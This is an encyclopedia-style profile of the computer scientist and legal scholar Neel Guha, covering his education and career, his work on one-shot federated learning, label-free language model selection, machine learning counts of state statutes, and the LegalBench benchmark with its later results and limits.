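# Neel Guha: education, career and work in computer science and law

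## Education, posts and collaborators, 2014 to 2026

Neel Guha, a computer scientist and legal scholar, has been an associate professor at Columbia Law School in New York since 1 July 2026. He teaches Torts to first-year students. He builds and tests artificial intelligence (AI) systems for legal work, uses machine learning to search bodies of law too large for anyone to read, and writes about how regulators and courts should deal with AI, often using medicine as the example.

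Nearly all of Guha's work is joint. His Columbia Law School faculty page lists 26 legal and computer science papers, all co-authored, and he is first or joint first author on eleven of them. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2023) has fifty authors, with Guha somewhere in the middle. His main solo work is a working paper, *Designing Application-Specific AI Regulation*, which he presented at eleven law school faculty workshops between October 2025 and February 2026 while looking for an academic post.

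In machine learning, a model is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical settings that a training procedure adjusts to fit data, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote by hand. Labelled data are examples that carry the correct answer, such as contract clauses that a lawyer has sorted by type; researchers use them to train or test models. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from large amounts of text and can answer questions and follow written instructions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules for measuring and comparing AI systems. Harvard Law School's course page *Torts* briefly defines a tort as "a civil wrong not arising from contract". For example, a driver who carelessly injures a pedestrian commits a tort and may have to pay compensation.

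### Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, 2014 to 2019

Guha studied at Stanford University from 2014 to 2018 and graduated with a BS in computer science with honours. His thesis was titled *Aggregating Model Spaces*. His CV of March 2026 lists four jobs he held while studying for the degree. He was a research assistant at Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science in summer 2015 and a software engineering intern at Google in summer 2016. In spring 2017 he was a policy intern at the US Federal Communications Commission, and that summer he worked in software engineering at Laserlike.

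In a profile Columbia Law School published when he arrived there, Guha traced his interest in law to a civil rights law course he took during an undergraduate semester in Washington, D.C., because he needed the credit. He loved the course and was surprised by how much law resembled computer science. He says both fields are about "designing systems under constraints". Lawyers design rules and institutions, and computer scientists design algorithms and software.

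The comparison between law and computer science is about design. Someone drafting a statute has to allow for what an agency can afford to enforce, much as an engineer has to allow for limited memory and time. This is a looser comparison than the old idea that legal reasoning is a kind of computation. Guha did not act on it at first, and expected to return to the law at about 45.

Instead he went to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh for a master's degree in machine learning, which he finished in 2019. His adviser was Virginia Smith, whose research, according to an MIT Technology Review speaker biography, covers optimisation, privacy, fairness and robustness when data sit on many separate machines. With Smith and Ameet Talwalkar, Guha wrote a paper on one-shot federated learning, which trains a shared model across many devices in a single round of communication while the data stay on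 each device. He presented the paper, the earliest on his publication list, at a workshop in Montreal in December 2018.

At Carnegie Mellon, Guha also attended a lecture on algorithmic fairness, the study of how to define, measure and reduce unfairness in automated decisions. The professor showed two slides side by side, one with a machine learning equation and the other with the words "disparate impact". Under that doctrine in US discrimination law, a rule that looks neutral can still be unlawful if it falls more heavily on a protected group. The two slides are related because a legal question about unequal outcomes can become a calculation, made by splitting a model's decisions by group and comparing the rates. Guha says the slides left him "blown away" and led him back to law and to Stanford, for a JD/PhD, a combined programme for a US law degree (Juris Doctor) and a research doctorate.

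Guha told this story in hindsight to an employer's news office, and the record is a little more complicated. He had already tried policy work at the Federal Communications Commission before he reached Carnegie Mellon, and after the lecture he also kept working outside law. From 2018 to 2020 he held research assistant posts in Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science and in a mechanical engineering laboratory at Stanford. In a 2019 workshop paper, he, Zhecheng Wang, Matt Wytock and Arun Majumdar applied machine learning to running an electricity grid cheaply within its physical limits. Still, one early paper, with "disparate coverage" in its title, looks very much like an application of the lecture. It is a bias audit of the mobility data behind Covid-19 policy, which Guha wrote with Amanda Coston, the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho and three others.

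### The two Stanford degrees

Before starting his JD and PhD, Guha joined the two groups where he would later do research. In 2019 he became a graduate student fellow at RegLab, Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab, and for 2019–2020 he was a visiting student at Hazy Research, Christopher Ré's machine learning group in the computer science department. He started the JD at Stanford Law School in 2020 and the PhD in computer science, advised by Ré, in 2021.

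At the law school, he was a member editor of the *Stanford Law Review* for volume 74, in 2021, and senior articles editor for volume 75, in 2022. In June 2023 he helped Ho prepare a session on AI for the judicial conference of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. He also continued to teach computer science, as a teaching assistant for Mathematical Foundations of Computing in the summer and autumn of 2024.

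Guha's doctoral thesis is called *Insights from Law for Building and Evaluating AI Systems*. Judging by its title, the thesis is about what people who build AI can learn from law, whereas most work on AI and law is about what computers can do for lawyers.

Stanford awarded Guha the JD in 2026, but published accounts conflict on whether it has also awarded him the PhD. Columbia Law School wrote in its profile that he would finish the doctorate in September 2026. Its faculty page describes him as "in the final stages" and lists the degree as "expected 2026". Guha also lists it as "expected 2026" on an undated CV that already includes the Columbia post. But Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) called him "a recent Stanford CS PhD/JD graduate" in *Legal AI's Legibility Problem*, an article on legal benchmarks dated 20 July 2026. HAI was probably early, since Columbia's profile gives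 a specific month and Guha is best placed to know the status of his own degree. None of these accounts confirms whether he finished in September.

Guha told Columbia that teaching Torts appeals to him partly because AI cases are about to stretch the subject. He named litigation over chatbots, health care and self-driving cars. Columbia Law School scheduled him to speak in its *Colloquium in AI and Law* on 3 December 2026.

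### Groups and co-authors

An older version of Guha's website describes his research as four questions: which legal reasoning tasks large language models can do well, how to improve these models without labelled data or human supervision, what machine learning can reveal about the law and legal institutions, and how to govern AI. His collaborators can be grouped by roughly the same topics.

Ré's group, Hazy Research, works on the question about labelled data. It describes its interests as the foundations of machine learning systems and learning from "increasingly weak forms of supervision", which means using fewer or rougher labels than experts would supply by hand. This matters a good deal in law, where labelling examples requires lawyers, whose time is expensive. Ré is a co-author on ten of the nineteen computer science papers on Columbia's list. The first, *Bootleg* (2021), is about working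 out which person, place or thing a name in a text refers to, and Guha was fifth of its seven authors. Guha later shared first authorship with Mayee Chen, another researcher in the group, on *Embroid* (2023) and *Smoothie* (2024), two methods for getting better answers from language models without labels. Chen is also a co-author on two more papers.

Stanford Law School's *Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab* describes RegLab as a team of engineers, data scientists, social scientists and legal experts who work with government agencies, from federal departments down to cities. The lab's projects have included an overhaul of tax auditing and a search through millions of property records for racial covenants, clauses that barred people from a home because of their race. Ho, who directs the lab, is a professor of law and of political science and, according to Stanford HAI's *Daniel E.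 Ho*, of computer science by courtesy, so he had already combined the fields Guha was setting out to combine.

Guha did most of his work on legal AI with Ho. In 2021 he and Lucia Zheng shared first authorship of *When Does Pretraining Help?*, written with Ho, Peter Henderson and Brandon Anderson. The paper studies whether models do better on legal tasks after training on legal text. Henderson, who is also a co-author on five other papers on the list, led *Pile of Law* (2022) with Mark Krass, which gathered 256 gigabytes of legal text for training models. Guha, Ho, Ré and Julian Nyarko, a Stanford law professor, led LegalBench (2023), a benchmark of legal reasoning with forty authors. On another old version of the website, Guha says he led its creation. Guha, Nyarko and Ho also worked together on a 2026 paper about who should test legal AI and how. Guha compares such testing to clinical trials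 for drugs, crash tests for cars and stress tests for banks.

Diego Zambrano, also a law professor at Stanford, works with Guha on civil procedure, the rules by which lawsuits run. They began with a 2022 article, written with Henderson, on software for discovery, the stage of a case in which each side must hand over relevant documents. They then used machine learning to find provisions across state statutes, first with Austin Peters and Jeffrey Xia and later as a pair. Guha explains on his website that scholars who study law empirically have been limited to questions for which they could build a data set by hand, and that a machine able to read statutes cheaply would let them ask how many provisions of a given kind exist in every state code. He gave a talk on this subject, titled "Legal Telescopes", at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center in February 2026. Such a count is useful only if the machine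 reads the statutes accurately, which is partly why so much of Guha's other work is about testing.

Guha has had his most varied group of collaborators on the fourth question, how to govern AI. Ho and Christie Lawrence were among his ten co-authors on a 2024 law review article about the practical limits of AI regulation. On medical liability, he has worked only with the health law scholar Michelle Mello, who is first author on both of their journal articles, in *JAMA Health Forum* (2023) and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (2024). In August 2023, Mello and Guha presented their argument to the anaesthesiology department of Stanford's medical school.

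### Prizes, funding and disclosures

*When Does Pretraining Help?* won the Carole Hafner Best Paper Award at the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law in 2021, the most substantial research prize on Guha's record. Stanford Law School also gave him two prizes that year. He won the Gerald Gunther Prize for health law, two years before his first article with Mello, and the John Hart Ely Prize for a policy course on creating a national research cloud, a shared computing resource for academic researchers. He contributed to the data privacy and cybersecurity sections of the white paper on the same proposal. The electricity grid paper received an honourable mention at a climate change workshop in 2019. Guha was a finalist for two large graduate scholarships, Knight-Hennessy in 2020 and the Paul and Daisy Soros Fellowship for New Americans in 2021. In 2026 he appeared on a *National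 Law Review* list of fifty legal innovators in academia.

Columbia Law School describes Guha's research on AI evaluation as "widely adopted" in the legal technology industry, and his early writing on reporting harmful incidents with advanced models as influential in current policy. The school is describing its own new hire, and its page gives no figures to support either claim.

Stanford funded much of Guha's doctoral work. In 2023 he won the Stanford Interdisciplinary Graduate Fellowship and a graduate fellowship from HAI. *There is no free benchmark*, a 2026 paper by Guha, Zhang and colleagues, contains the fullest statement of his outside interests. It lists the interdisciplinary fellowship, HAI and Hazy Research as his funders and discloses past consulting for Snorkel AI and Casetext, but gives no dates or sums.

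Both companies have some connection to his research. Snorkel AI sells tools for producing labelled data, and Ré, his doctoral adviser, is a co-founder, according to Snorkel AI's *Chris Ré*. Casetext made AI research software for lawyers, the kind of product for which the benchmarking paper calls for outside testing. Past consulting like this is common among computer scientists, and vendors would have had little reason to fund the paper's argument that the public knows too little about how well such products work.

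## Machine learning methods and their use on state statutes

### One-shot federated learning

Guha's first paper deals with a practical problem in training models on data stored on people's phones. The owners may not want to share the data, and uploading them is slow. In federated learning, the data stay on the devices. A server sends out a first version of a model, each device adjusts the settings a little using its own data, and the server completes the round by averaging the adjusted settings and sending out the result. Averaging works only while the devices' versions stay fairly close to each other, so each round makes limited progress and training takes many rounds, and even more when the devices hold different kinds of data. Turazza, Picone and Mamei (2026), in *The Gaussian-Head OFL Family*, cite experiments with handwritten digits in which the standard method needed 18 rounds to reach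 99% accuracy when every device had a similar mix of digits, and 206 when the mixes differed.

Guha, Talwalkar and Smith (2019), in *One-Shot Federated Learning*, proposed a method that needs only one round of communication. They cite earlier theory on why the simplest approach, letting every device finish training and then averaging all the settings once, works badly with many devices. With N examples spread over m devices, the error shrinks roughly as 1/√N + m/N, and the second term is harmless only if m is no bigger than √N. One of their data sets has 3,462 devices, but its 406,048 examples would allow only about 637.

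So they average the models' predictions and leave the settings alone. The method has four steps:

1. Each device trains its own model to completion. The paper uses support vector machines, which sort examples into two classes by drawing a boundary between them. A device picks the settings w that minimise its average error plus a penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², which discourages a boundary that fits a few examples too closely.
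2. The server collects up to k of these models. It can take the ones that score best on data their own devices held back, the ones with the most training data, or a random set. Under the first two rules, a device that falls below a preset standard sends nothing, which saves bandwidth.
3. The server combines the models into an ensemble by averaging their predictions: F(x) = [f₁(x) + … + f_k(x)] / k.
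4. If the ensemble is too big to send back to the devices, the server distils it into a smaller model. It needs some extra data for this, though the data can be unlabelled. The ensemble scores each extra example, and the server trains the small model to reproduce the scores, minimising the average squared difference.

Distillation also helps with privacy. A support vector machine of this type contains some of its training examples, so sending the ensemble to every phone would send people's data to strangers. The distilled model contains examples only from the extra data. But distillation doesn't protect the owners' data from the server, which has already received the original models.

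In an invented example, phones A, B and C hold 100, 60 and 5 labelled messages, and the task is to tell friendly messages from hostile ones. The server accepts models only from phones with at least 30 messages, so A and B each send one and C sends none. The table gives the scores for five new messages on phone C, where a higher score means friendlier.

| Message | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
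| Friendly 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Friendly 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Hostile 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Hostile 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Hostile 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 |

The paper measures success by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The table contains six pairs of one friendly and one hostile message. Models A and B each rank four pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.67. They make different mistakes, some of which cancel out, so their average ranks five correctly, for an AUC of 0.83. Phone C has too few messages to train a useful model of its own, which would give every message the same score, for an AUC of 0.5. The ensemble therefore improves phone C's AUC by 67%. If a model trained on all 165 messages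 ranked every pair correctly, the ensemble would reach 83% of that model's AUC.

On average, the paper's methods had an AUC 51.5% higher than that of models trained on a single device's data, and about 90.1% of the AUC of a global model trained on everyone's data. (The paper's wording is "within 90.1%", which taken literally would be a much weaker claim.) The paper describes the global model as unattainable because training it would require pooling data that must stay on the devices.

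These averages come from three data sets, all divided by person or device. In the handwriting set, the task is to tell upper-case from lower-case letters. The second set has 161,966 tweets from 4,000 users, which the models sort into positive and negative. The third has 2,469 sensor readings from 38 Google Glass devices, which the models use to tell eating from other activities. Ensembles beat the local models on all three. On the two large sets, an ensemble of selected models also beat one made from every device's model, so including the weaker models hurt performance somewhat.

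Both headline figures slightly overstate the method's performance. Devices with too few training examples, fewer than 60 for handwriting or 30 for the other two datasets, were given a constant model, which scores exactly 0.5. Their owners would benefit from an ensemble, but the constant models' low scores lower the local baseline and raise the relative gain. The 90.1% figure is high partly because a model that had learned nothing would still get more than half of the ideal's AUC. If the ideal scored 0.90, the ensemble would score 0.81, and its advantage over guessing would be only 78% of the ideal's.

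The distilled model nearly matched the ensemble with fairly little extra data, but Guha and his coauthors took those data from the devices themselves, and a real server would have to find similar data elsewhere. They did not compare their method with ordinary federated learning, because they knew of no way to train this kind of support vector machine over many rounds while keeping all the data local. The paper therefore does not show how much accuracy is lost by using a single round. It describes the work as a preliminary investigation and suggests trying deep neural networks and allowing a few rounds.

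### What later work found

In *One-Shot Federated Learning* (2021), Salehkaleybar, Sharifnassab and Golestani derived the smallest error any one-round method can achieve. Each of m machines has n examples and sends one message of at most B bits to a server, which estimates d numbers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the smallest error is the larger of 1/(√n · (mB)^(1/d)) and 1/√(mn). The second expression is the error from pooling all the data. The first depends on the communication limit, and with short messages it is the larger of the two once d is 3 or more. With d = 10, halving the error would take about 1,000 times as many machines, compared with four times as many if the server had all the data.

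They also designed an algorithm that nearly reaches this limit. Its error goes to zero as machines are added, even if each machine has only one example. Simple averaging of settings can fail to do this. In one case they give, the right answer is about 0.436, but the average settles at 0.5 however many machines are used.

The theory covers convex problems, in which every local minimum is also a global one, and assumes that all machines draw their data from the same source. Its bounds are tight only when there are far more machines than parameters to estimate. Deep networks are not convex and have too many parameters to meet that last condition, and real phones do not all draw their data from the same source.

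The original method's main weakness turned out to be differences between the devices' data. Allouah, Dhasade and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Ensembling in One-Shot Federated Learning*, tested an equal-weight ensemble of neural networks, in the style of the 2019 paper, on small photographs in ten classes spread over 20 devices. It classified 15.7% correctly with the most uneven of three splits, where guessing would get 10%, and 48.4% with the least uneven. A network trained only on cats and dogs will label a ship as one or the other, and equal weighting counts that prediction as much as any other network's.

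Their remedy is to send the collected models back to the devices, which then train a small network together to combine the models' predictions. This raised the two scores to 44.2% and 75.6%, close to what a multi-round method achieved. It needs about four times as much communication as a one-shot method, and the small network takes several rounds to train, so it is a compromise of the kind the 2019 paper had suggested.

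The other common complaint is about the extra data. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *One-shot Federated Learning Methods* that public data may not resemble the private data and can teach the final model the wrong things. Their survey, which credits the 2019 paper with the one-round setting, concludes that one-shot methods still do worse than multi-round ones. It also reports that combining models before distilling works better than the reverse, but it wrongly lists the 2019 method among those that distill first.

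Turazza and colleagues use neither the extra data nor the device models. Every device uses the same pretrained network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then sends the server only totals: how many examples it has of each class, the sums of their numbers, and the sums of their squares or products. The server adds these up, calculates the average and spread of each class, and builds a classifier from them. The combined totals are the same however the examples are divided among the devices, so uneven data do not make the classifier worse. On the ten-class photographs, one version got 86.1% right under every split, while fifty rounds of the standard method got 77.4% on the most uneven split and 91.5% on the least uneven.

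It is not a general replacement for many rounds. On photographs of house numbers, its best score was 62.2%, while the standard method scored 78.8% even on the most uneven split. Its score also depends heavily on the pretrained network, ranging from 81.4% to 91.3% on the ten-class photographs. *One-Shot Federated Ridge Regression* (2026) also adds up totals, but for simpler linear and kernel models, where one round gives exactly the same answer as pooling the data. All of the paper's experiments use synthetic data.

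*Revisiting Federated Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that when devices adapt a large pretrained model to a new task, one round of communication works about as well as many for the same total amount of training, and slightly better for a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. The newer methods still use a single round, as Guha's paper did, but they have replaced most of the rest of its method.

### Choosing among language models without an answer key

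Averaging helped phone C because models A and B made different mistakes. *Smoothie* (Guha, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is based on the idea that the same fact can help to judge models when nobody knows the right answers. Someone building a chatbot can choose from many language models, and the best one for summarising may not be the best for trivia. Developers usually choose by testing the models on labelled examples.

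Smoothie runs every model on the same input and turns each answer into a list of numbers, an embedding, that places answers with similar meanings close together. It then measures how far apart the answers are. Write e₁ for the average squared distance between model 1's answers and the unknown true answers, and d₁₂ for the average squared distance between the answers of models 1 and 2. If the models' errors are independent, then d₁₂ = e₁ + e₂, and likewise for the other pairs. Three models give three equations with three unknowns, and the solution for the first is

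e₁ = (d₁₂ + d₁₃ − d₂₃) / 2.

Suppose that d₁₂ = 5, d₁₃ = 6 and d₂₃ = 9. Then e₁ = 1, e₂ = 4 and e₃ = 5, so model 1 is probably the best, even though no correct answers were available. With more than three models, Smoothie averages over every group of three. One version gives each model a single score for a whole task. Another scores the models separately for each input, using only the most similar inputs, and sends the input to the highest-scoring model.

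Guha and colleagues tested the first version on seven tasks, including summarising news, answering trivia questions and extracting definitions from legal text. They ran each task with a group of four small models and a group of five larger ones. Smoothie picked the best model in nine of these 14 combinations, compared with about three expected from picking at random. On the legal task with the larger models, the model it picked got 70.9% right, compared with 58.5% for a random pick and 69.4% for a model picked using 50 labelled examples. Smoothie did badly on trivia with the small models, where its pick scored 32.1%, slightly below a random pick, while the model picked using labelled examples scored 38.7%.

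The second version did better on mixed tasks. On a mix of reading comprehension, trivia and definitions, it scored 58.7% with the small models, ten points above random choice and six above the best single model. With the larger models, it beat the best single model by less than two points.

Smoothie's weakness is its assumption that the models' errors are independent. Language models learn from much the same text and may well repeat the same misconception, in which case Smoothie would treat their agreement as a sign of quality. The paper lists this assumption among its limitations, along with the fact that Smoothie ignores the cost of running each model.

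*Embroid* (2023) finds similar texts that a language model has labeled differently and corrects the likely mistakes. According to Guha's *publications* page, this raised scores by an average of 7.3 points on one model, GPT-JT. Guha is the first of the paper's three joint first authors. He is also fourth of eleven authors on *Cartridges* (2026), which, judging by its title, is about compact ways for a model to store long texts.

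### Counting private rights of action

Guha's work with Zambrano on state statutes began with private rights of action, provisions that let private parties sue to enforce a statute. These provisions had become a national controversy after Texas passed Senate Bill 8, an abortion law. The law let anyone enforce it by suing a provider and barred the government from enforcing it, to avoid a challenge in federal court.

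Sean Farhang, the leading scholar of private enforcement in federal law, had identified around 300 federal provisions that create a private right to sue, but nobody had a figure for the states. Guha and Zambrano (2024) explain in *The State Statutes Project* why an ordinary search could not produce one. Legislatures use no standard phrase to create this right, and the commercial databases Westlaw and Lexis often report only "10,000+" results, without making clear what counts as one result. A machine learning model can work without a standard phrase because it learns to recognise such provisions from labelled examples, often hundreds or thousands of them.

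For *Private Enforcement in the States* (2023), Zambrano, Guha, Peters and Xia applied machine learning to the codes of all fifty states. In an article for the website ProMarket, Xia, Zambrano and colleagues say the codes covered 2003 to 2020 and put the number of private rights of action at 3,500 on a conservative estimate and around 10,000 on the most liberal one. These rights cover subjects from antitrust and employment to veterinary care and gravedigging. The count depends heavily on how broadly one defines a private right of action, but both estimates are far above the federal figure. The average per state is only 70 to 200, which is fewer than in federal law.

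The four authors also used the count to test Farhang's theory that Congress creates private rights of action when the other party holds the presidency, because it does not trust the president's agencies to enforce the law. The theory fits the federal record well. In the states, the authors found no meaningful link between divided government and new private rights of action, and no link with control by either party. A few of their measures of related clauses, on legal fees and damages, gave the theory some support, but their preferred measures did not.

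They suggest three reasons why states differ. Many states elect their attorney general separately from the governor, so legislators cannot easily predict how vigorously the executive will enforce a law. State agencies may also be weaker than federal ones, which makes private lawsuits more attractive. States also copy from each other and from model laws. For example, more than 40 have adopted a model act on sports agents that gives student athletes a right to sue.

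The model-law explanation seems the most promising, since a legislature that adopts a ready-made act may adopt the right to sue with the rest of it. But these are hypotheses that the authors proposed after seeing the results. Finding no link is also weaker evidence than it would be with an exact count, because random mistakes in classifying provisions make a small effect harder to detect.

Before this work, claims about private enforcement in "the states" rested on a handful of examples, and the best-known theory was based entirely on Congress. The paper argues that civil procedure courses should now give state private rights of action a central place.

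### The State Statutes Project

Guha and Zambrano want to do the same for other kinds of provision, and propose a public database of all fifty state codes that labels each statute by topic, function and method of enforcement. The 2021 codes alone contain about 440 million words. Older methods needed a new training set for every label. Large language models make the plan affordable because they can work from a written description and a few examples. Guha and Zambrano also note that at least twelve language models have identified private rights of action with over 90% accuracy, on a task that is now part of LegalBench.

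As a trial, they searched the 2021 codes for provisions that touch on foreign affairs. They first filtered the text with a deliberately broad list of keywords. They then used a language model to classify each remaining provision as relevant or not, and checked results by hand.

| Type of provision | Found by the system | After hand-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Offices that promote the state's economy abroad | 553 sections | about 80% correct in a sample |
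| Limits on boycotts of particular countries | 78 enactments | 60 |
| Limits on foreign law or judgments in state courts | 64 enactments | 51 |
| Any foreign affairs content | 3,027 enactments | about 1,800 (estimate) |

The essay's introduction gives the unchecked figures for the first three types. The checked figures, which are better to cite, appear later in the essay. About two in five of the system's finds in the broad category were wrong, partly because the category is vague. For example, a Louisiana statute lets the state's medical board issue temporary permits only to citizens of Canada and the Philippines, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that is foreign policy or ordinary licensing. Other finds are clearer, and some are odd, such as the Compete with Canada Film Act, which Oklahoma passed in 2001 to attract Hollywood productions.

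A more serious gap in the hand-checking is that it covered only provisions the system had returned, so it measured how many of those were wrong but not how many others the system missed. The estimate of 1,800 corrects only for the first kind of error, and the true number could be higher. Guha and Zambrano acknowledge that their keywords may be incomplete and that a statute may refer to another part of the code instead of using the expected words. They make a similar criticism of an earlier survey of laws aimed at Chinese property buyers, which would miss a bill that referred to foreign state-owned entities without mentioning China. Their own method also starts with keywords, and a longer list reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

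Outsiders also could not easily repeat the count in 2024, because the researchers' contracts barred them from sharing the decades of state codes they had. They planned to build a public version from legislatures' websites. They call the results preliminary and promise more rigorous checks.

Later work suggests that many of the false positives are avoidable. *What Is the Law?* (2025) describes STARA, a RegLab system for searching statutes, on which Guha gave feedback. In a test on federal criminal statutes, 58% of the provisions that a language model alone picked out were correct. Better instructions raised this to 76%, and adding basic context raised it to 96%. The full system also found 99.8% of the provisions it should have, a figure that is missing from the foreign affairs trial.

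## LegalBench and the public testing of legal AI

### CaseHOLD

By 2021 several research teams had trained language models on legal text and found little or no improvement on legal tasks, even though lawyers tend to think of legal English as a language of its own. In *When Does Pretraining Help?* (2021), Zheng, Guha and colleagues suspected that the tasks were too easy, or too unlike the text the models had trained on. So they built a harder test, CaseHOLD, with 53,137 multiple-choice questions about holdings. A holding is the rule a court lays down when it applies the law to the facts of a case, and later litigants can rely on it.

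The researchers didn't need to pay lawyers to write the questions, because American judges often summarise a cited case's holding in brackets, starting with the word "holding". The researchers removed these summaries, and the model has to pick the missing one from five options using the text before it. The four wrong options are real holdings worded similarly to the right one, but different enough to tell apart. A law student got 94% right on a pilot version.

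The models were versions of BERT, an early Google language model trained on books and Wikipedia. One version got extra training on general text, so that longer training alone would not explain any advantage of the legal versions. It scored 0.623 on CaseHOLD using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both wrong picks and missed ones. A version trained only on court decisions, with a matching vocabulary, scored 0.695. Its advantage was less than 0.02 on two other tasks, spotting sentences that overrule an earlier case and spotting unfair terms in consumer contracts. Its advantage on CaseHOLD was also largest when there were few training questions.

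Training on legal text therefore helped most when the test looked like a court opinion and labelled data were scarce. BERT is far smaller than current models, so the size of its gain is weak evidence of how much they would benefit.

### How LegalBench works

Large language models need so few examples that researchers building a legal test no longer have to collect thousands of labelled questions for one task and can spend the same effort on many small ones. In August 2022 the LegalBench team published an open call for tasks and publicised it through mailing lists and conferences. They wanted tasks that lawyers would find useful in practice or interesting as a test of reasoning. The team checked the submissions for legal correctness, and the contributors became co-authors.

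*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 tasks from 36 sources, with an average of 563 examples each. Some tasks rework public data sets, some use data that legal scholars had coded by hand and never released, and some are new. Guha is responsible for maintaining the collection.

American law students learn to answer a problem by spotting the issue, recalling the rule, applying it to the facts and stating the conclusion. LegalBench treats each of these four steps as a separate type of reasoning and adds two more types, reading legal texts and understanding legal arguments. The table gives an example of each type, with three commercial models' 2023 scores out of 100.

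| Type | Tasks | Example | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | 17 | Does a post on a legal advice forum raise a question about welfare benefits? | 82.9 | 60.9 | 58.1 |
| Rule-recall | 5 | What are the four requirements for a class action in federal court? | 59.2 | 46.3 | 57.7 |
| Rule-conclusion | 12 | Which body of law governs this contract? | 89.9 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
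| Rule-application: correctness | same 12 | Explain the answer without errors | 82.2 | 58.5 | 61.4 |
| Rule-application: analysis | same 12 | Show how the rule leads to the answer | 79.7 | 44.2 | 59.0 |
| Interpretation | 118 | Does this clause let one party audit the other? | 75.2 | 72.6 | 67.4 |
| Rhetorical understanding | 10 | Does this sentence from a judgment define a term? | 79.4 | 66.7 | 68.9 |

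The paper uses a bicycle sale to show how to grade an explanation. Alice agrees to sell Bob her bike for $50. Under the rule in the prompt, the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of commercial rules, governs sales of movable goods, while the common law governs contracts for land and services. One sample answer is that the common law applies because it governs all goods, which misstates the rule, so the answer is incorrect. Another is that the Code applies. It contains no errors but does not connect the rule to the facts, so it passes for correctness and fails for analysis. A third passes on both counts because it includes the reasoning that a bike is a good and the Code governs goods.

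Grading the explanation also reveals correct answers based on bad reasoning. In one problem, Sophia from Nebraska sues Ava from Washington for $34,000. A federal court can hear this kind of case only if the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the court could not hear the case, but it also wrote that the parties failed the first condition because they were from different states.

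Someone with legal training marked the explanations by hand, using a written guide. In a later book chapter, *Building GenAI Benchmarks*, Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2024) recommend having several people label each example to catch mistakes and personal bias. They say legal tests often fall short of this because a lawyer's time can cost more than $1,000 an hour.

### What the scores showed in 2023

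The team tested 20 models: the three in the table and 17 smaller ones that anyone could download. GPT-4 had the highest average for every type of reasoning. Its lowest average was for recalling rules, where Claude-1 nearly matched it. This was consistent with lawyers' complaints at the time that chatbots misstated the law.

Some of the other scores are less impressive than they look. More than two thirds of the tasks have only two possible answers, and the scoring weights both answers equally, so a model that always answers yes scores 50 on them. GPT-3.5's score of 60.9 for issue-spotting was therefore not far above guessing.

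Scores also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. GPT-4 scored over 95 at recognising forum posts about immigration, traffic or estates, but 70.6 for torts, and only 47.8 on multiple-choice questions about merger agreements. On hearsay, the rule against using out-of-court statements to prove what they assert, it got 97% of the standard examples right but 45% of those where someone offered the statement for a different purpose, although there were only 20 such examples.

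When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 instructions in plain English instead of the technical language written for legal annotators, its score rose on four of five tasks, by as much as 21 points, and fell on the fifth. They treat their results as a lower bound, since better prompts might raise them.

### Whether it still separates the best models

A law firm choosing between two leading AI models would learn almost nothing from their LegalBench scores. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, listed 151 models on its LegalBench leaderboard on 13 October 2026. Claude Fable 5 came first with 88.56%, the top ten were within 1.6 points of each other, and the top fifty were within 4.8. Claude Opus 4.8, at 83.57%, was slightly below an early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much older and cheaper model. The test can still identify weak models. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, one of the models in the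 2023 study, scored 53.70%.

Some of the remaining errors may come from flawed questions. One question is where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit, but Vals AI acknowledges that Rule 5 also deals with notice. A model that answered mainly with Rule 5 and also mentioned Rule 4 got no credit. If enough questions are like this, no model will get close to 100%, and small differences between the top models mean even less.

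LegalBench has followed a fairly typical course for an AI test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models now saturate, within months, tests that their designers had expected to stay hard for years. Models are still far from mastering legal work itself. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* tests them on legal work that involves documents, spreadsheets and other files. Gemini 4 Argon, third on LegalBench with 88.30%, led this test on 30 October 2026 but completed only 27.08% of the tasks.

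### Its limits

Guha and colleagues listed most of LegalBench's limits themselves. The benchmark is in English and mostly about American law. Its texts are short because most models could take in only a few pages when the project began, while real contracts and statutory codes can run to hundreds. It tests each step of legal reasoning separately, whereas a lawyer has to apply all of them to one set of facts. It also leaves out reasoning by analogy with earlier cases, which is a large part of American lawyers' work.

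LegalBench's choice of subjects partly reflects who pays for data. It has 58 tasks on contracts and 58 on corporate law. Thirty-eight of its tasks come from one collection of contract clauses labelled by volunteers. Guha and colleagues report that the collection would otherwise have cost more than $2 million. They worry that tests will follow the interests of institutions that can afford them, even though people often justify legal AI by its promise for those who can't afford a lawyer.

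Every LegalBench question also has one right answer, which makes marking easy. But competent lawyers often disagree about whether a claim would succeed, and Guha and colleagues suggest judging models on their arguments in such cases. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint with Guha among its 21 authors, takes a similar approach. Sixteen US law professors wrote and answered 40 questions from contracts courses, then judged 2,918 anonymous comparisons of human and AI answers. On average the AI answers won 75% of the time, and the professors flagged 3.5% of them as harmful, compared with 12.1% of the answers by other professors.

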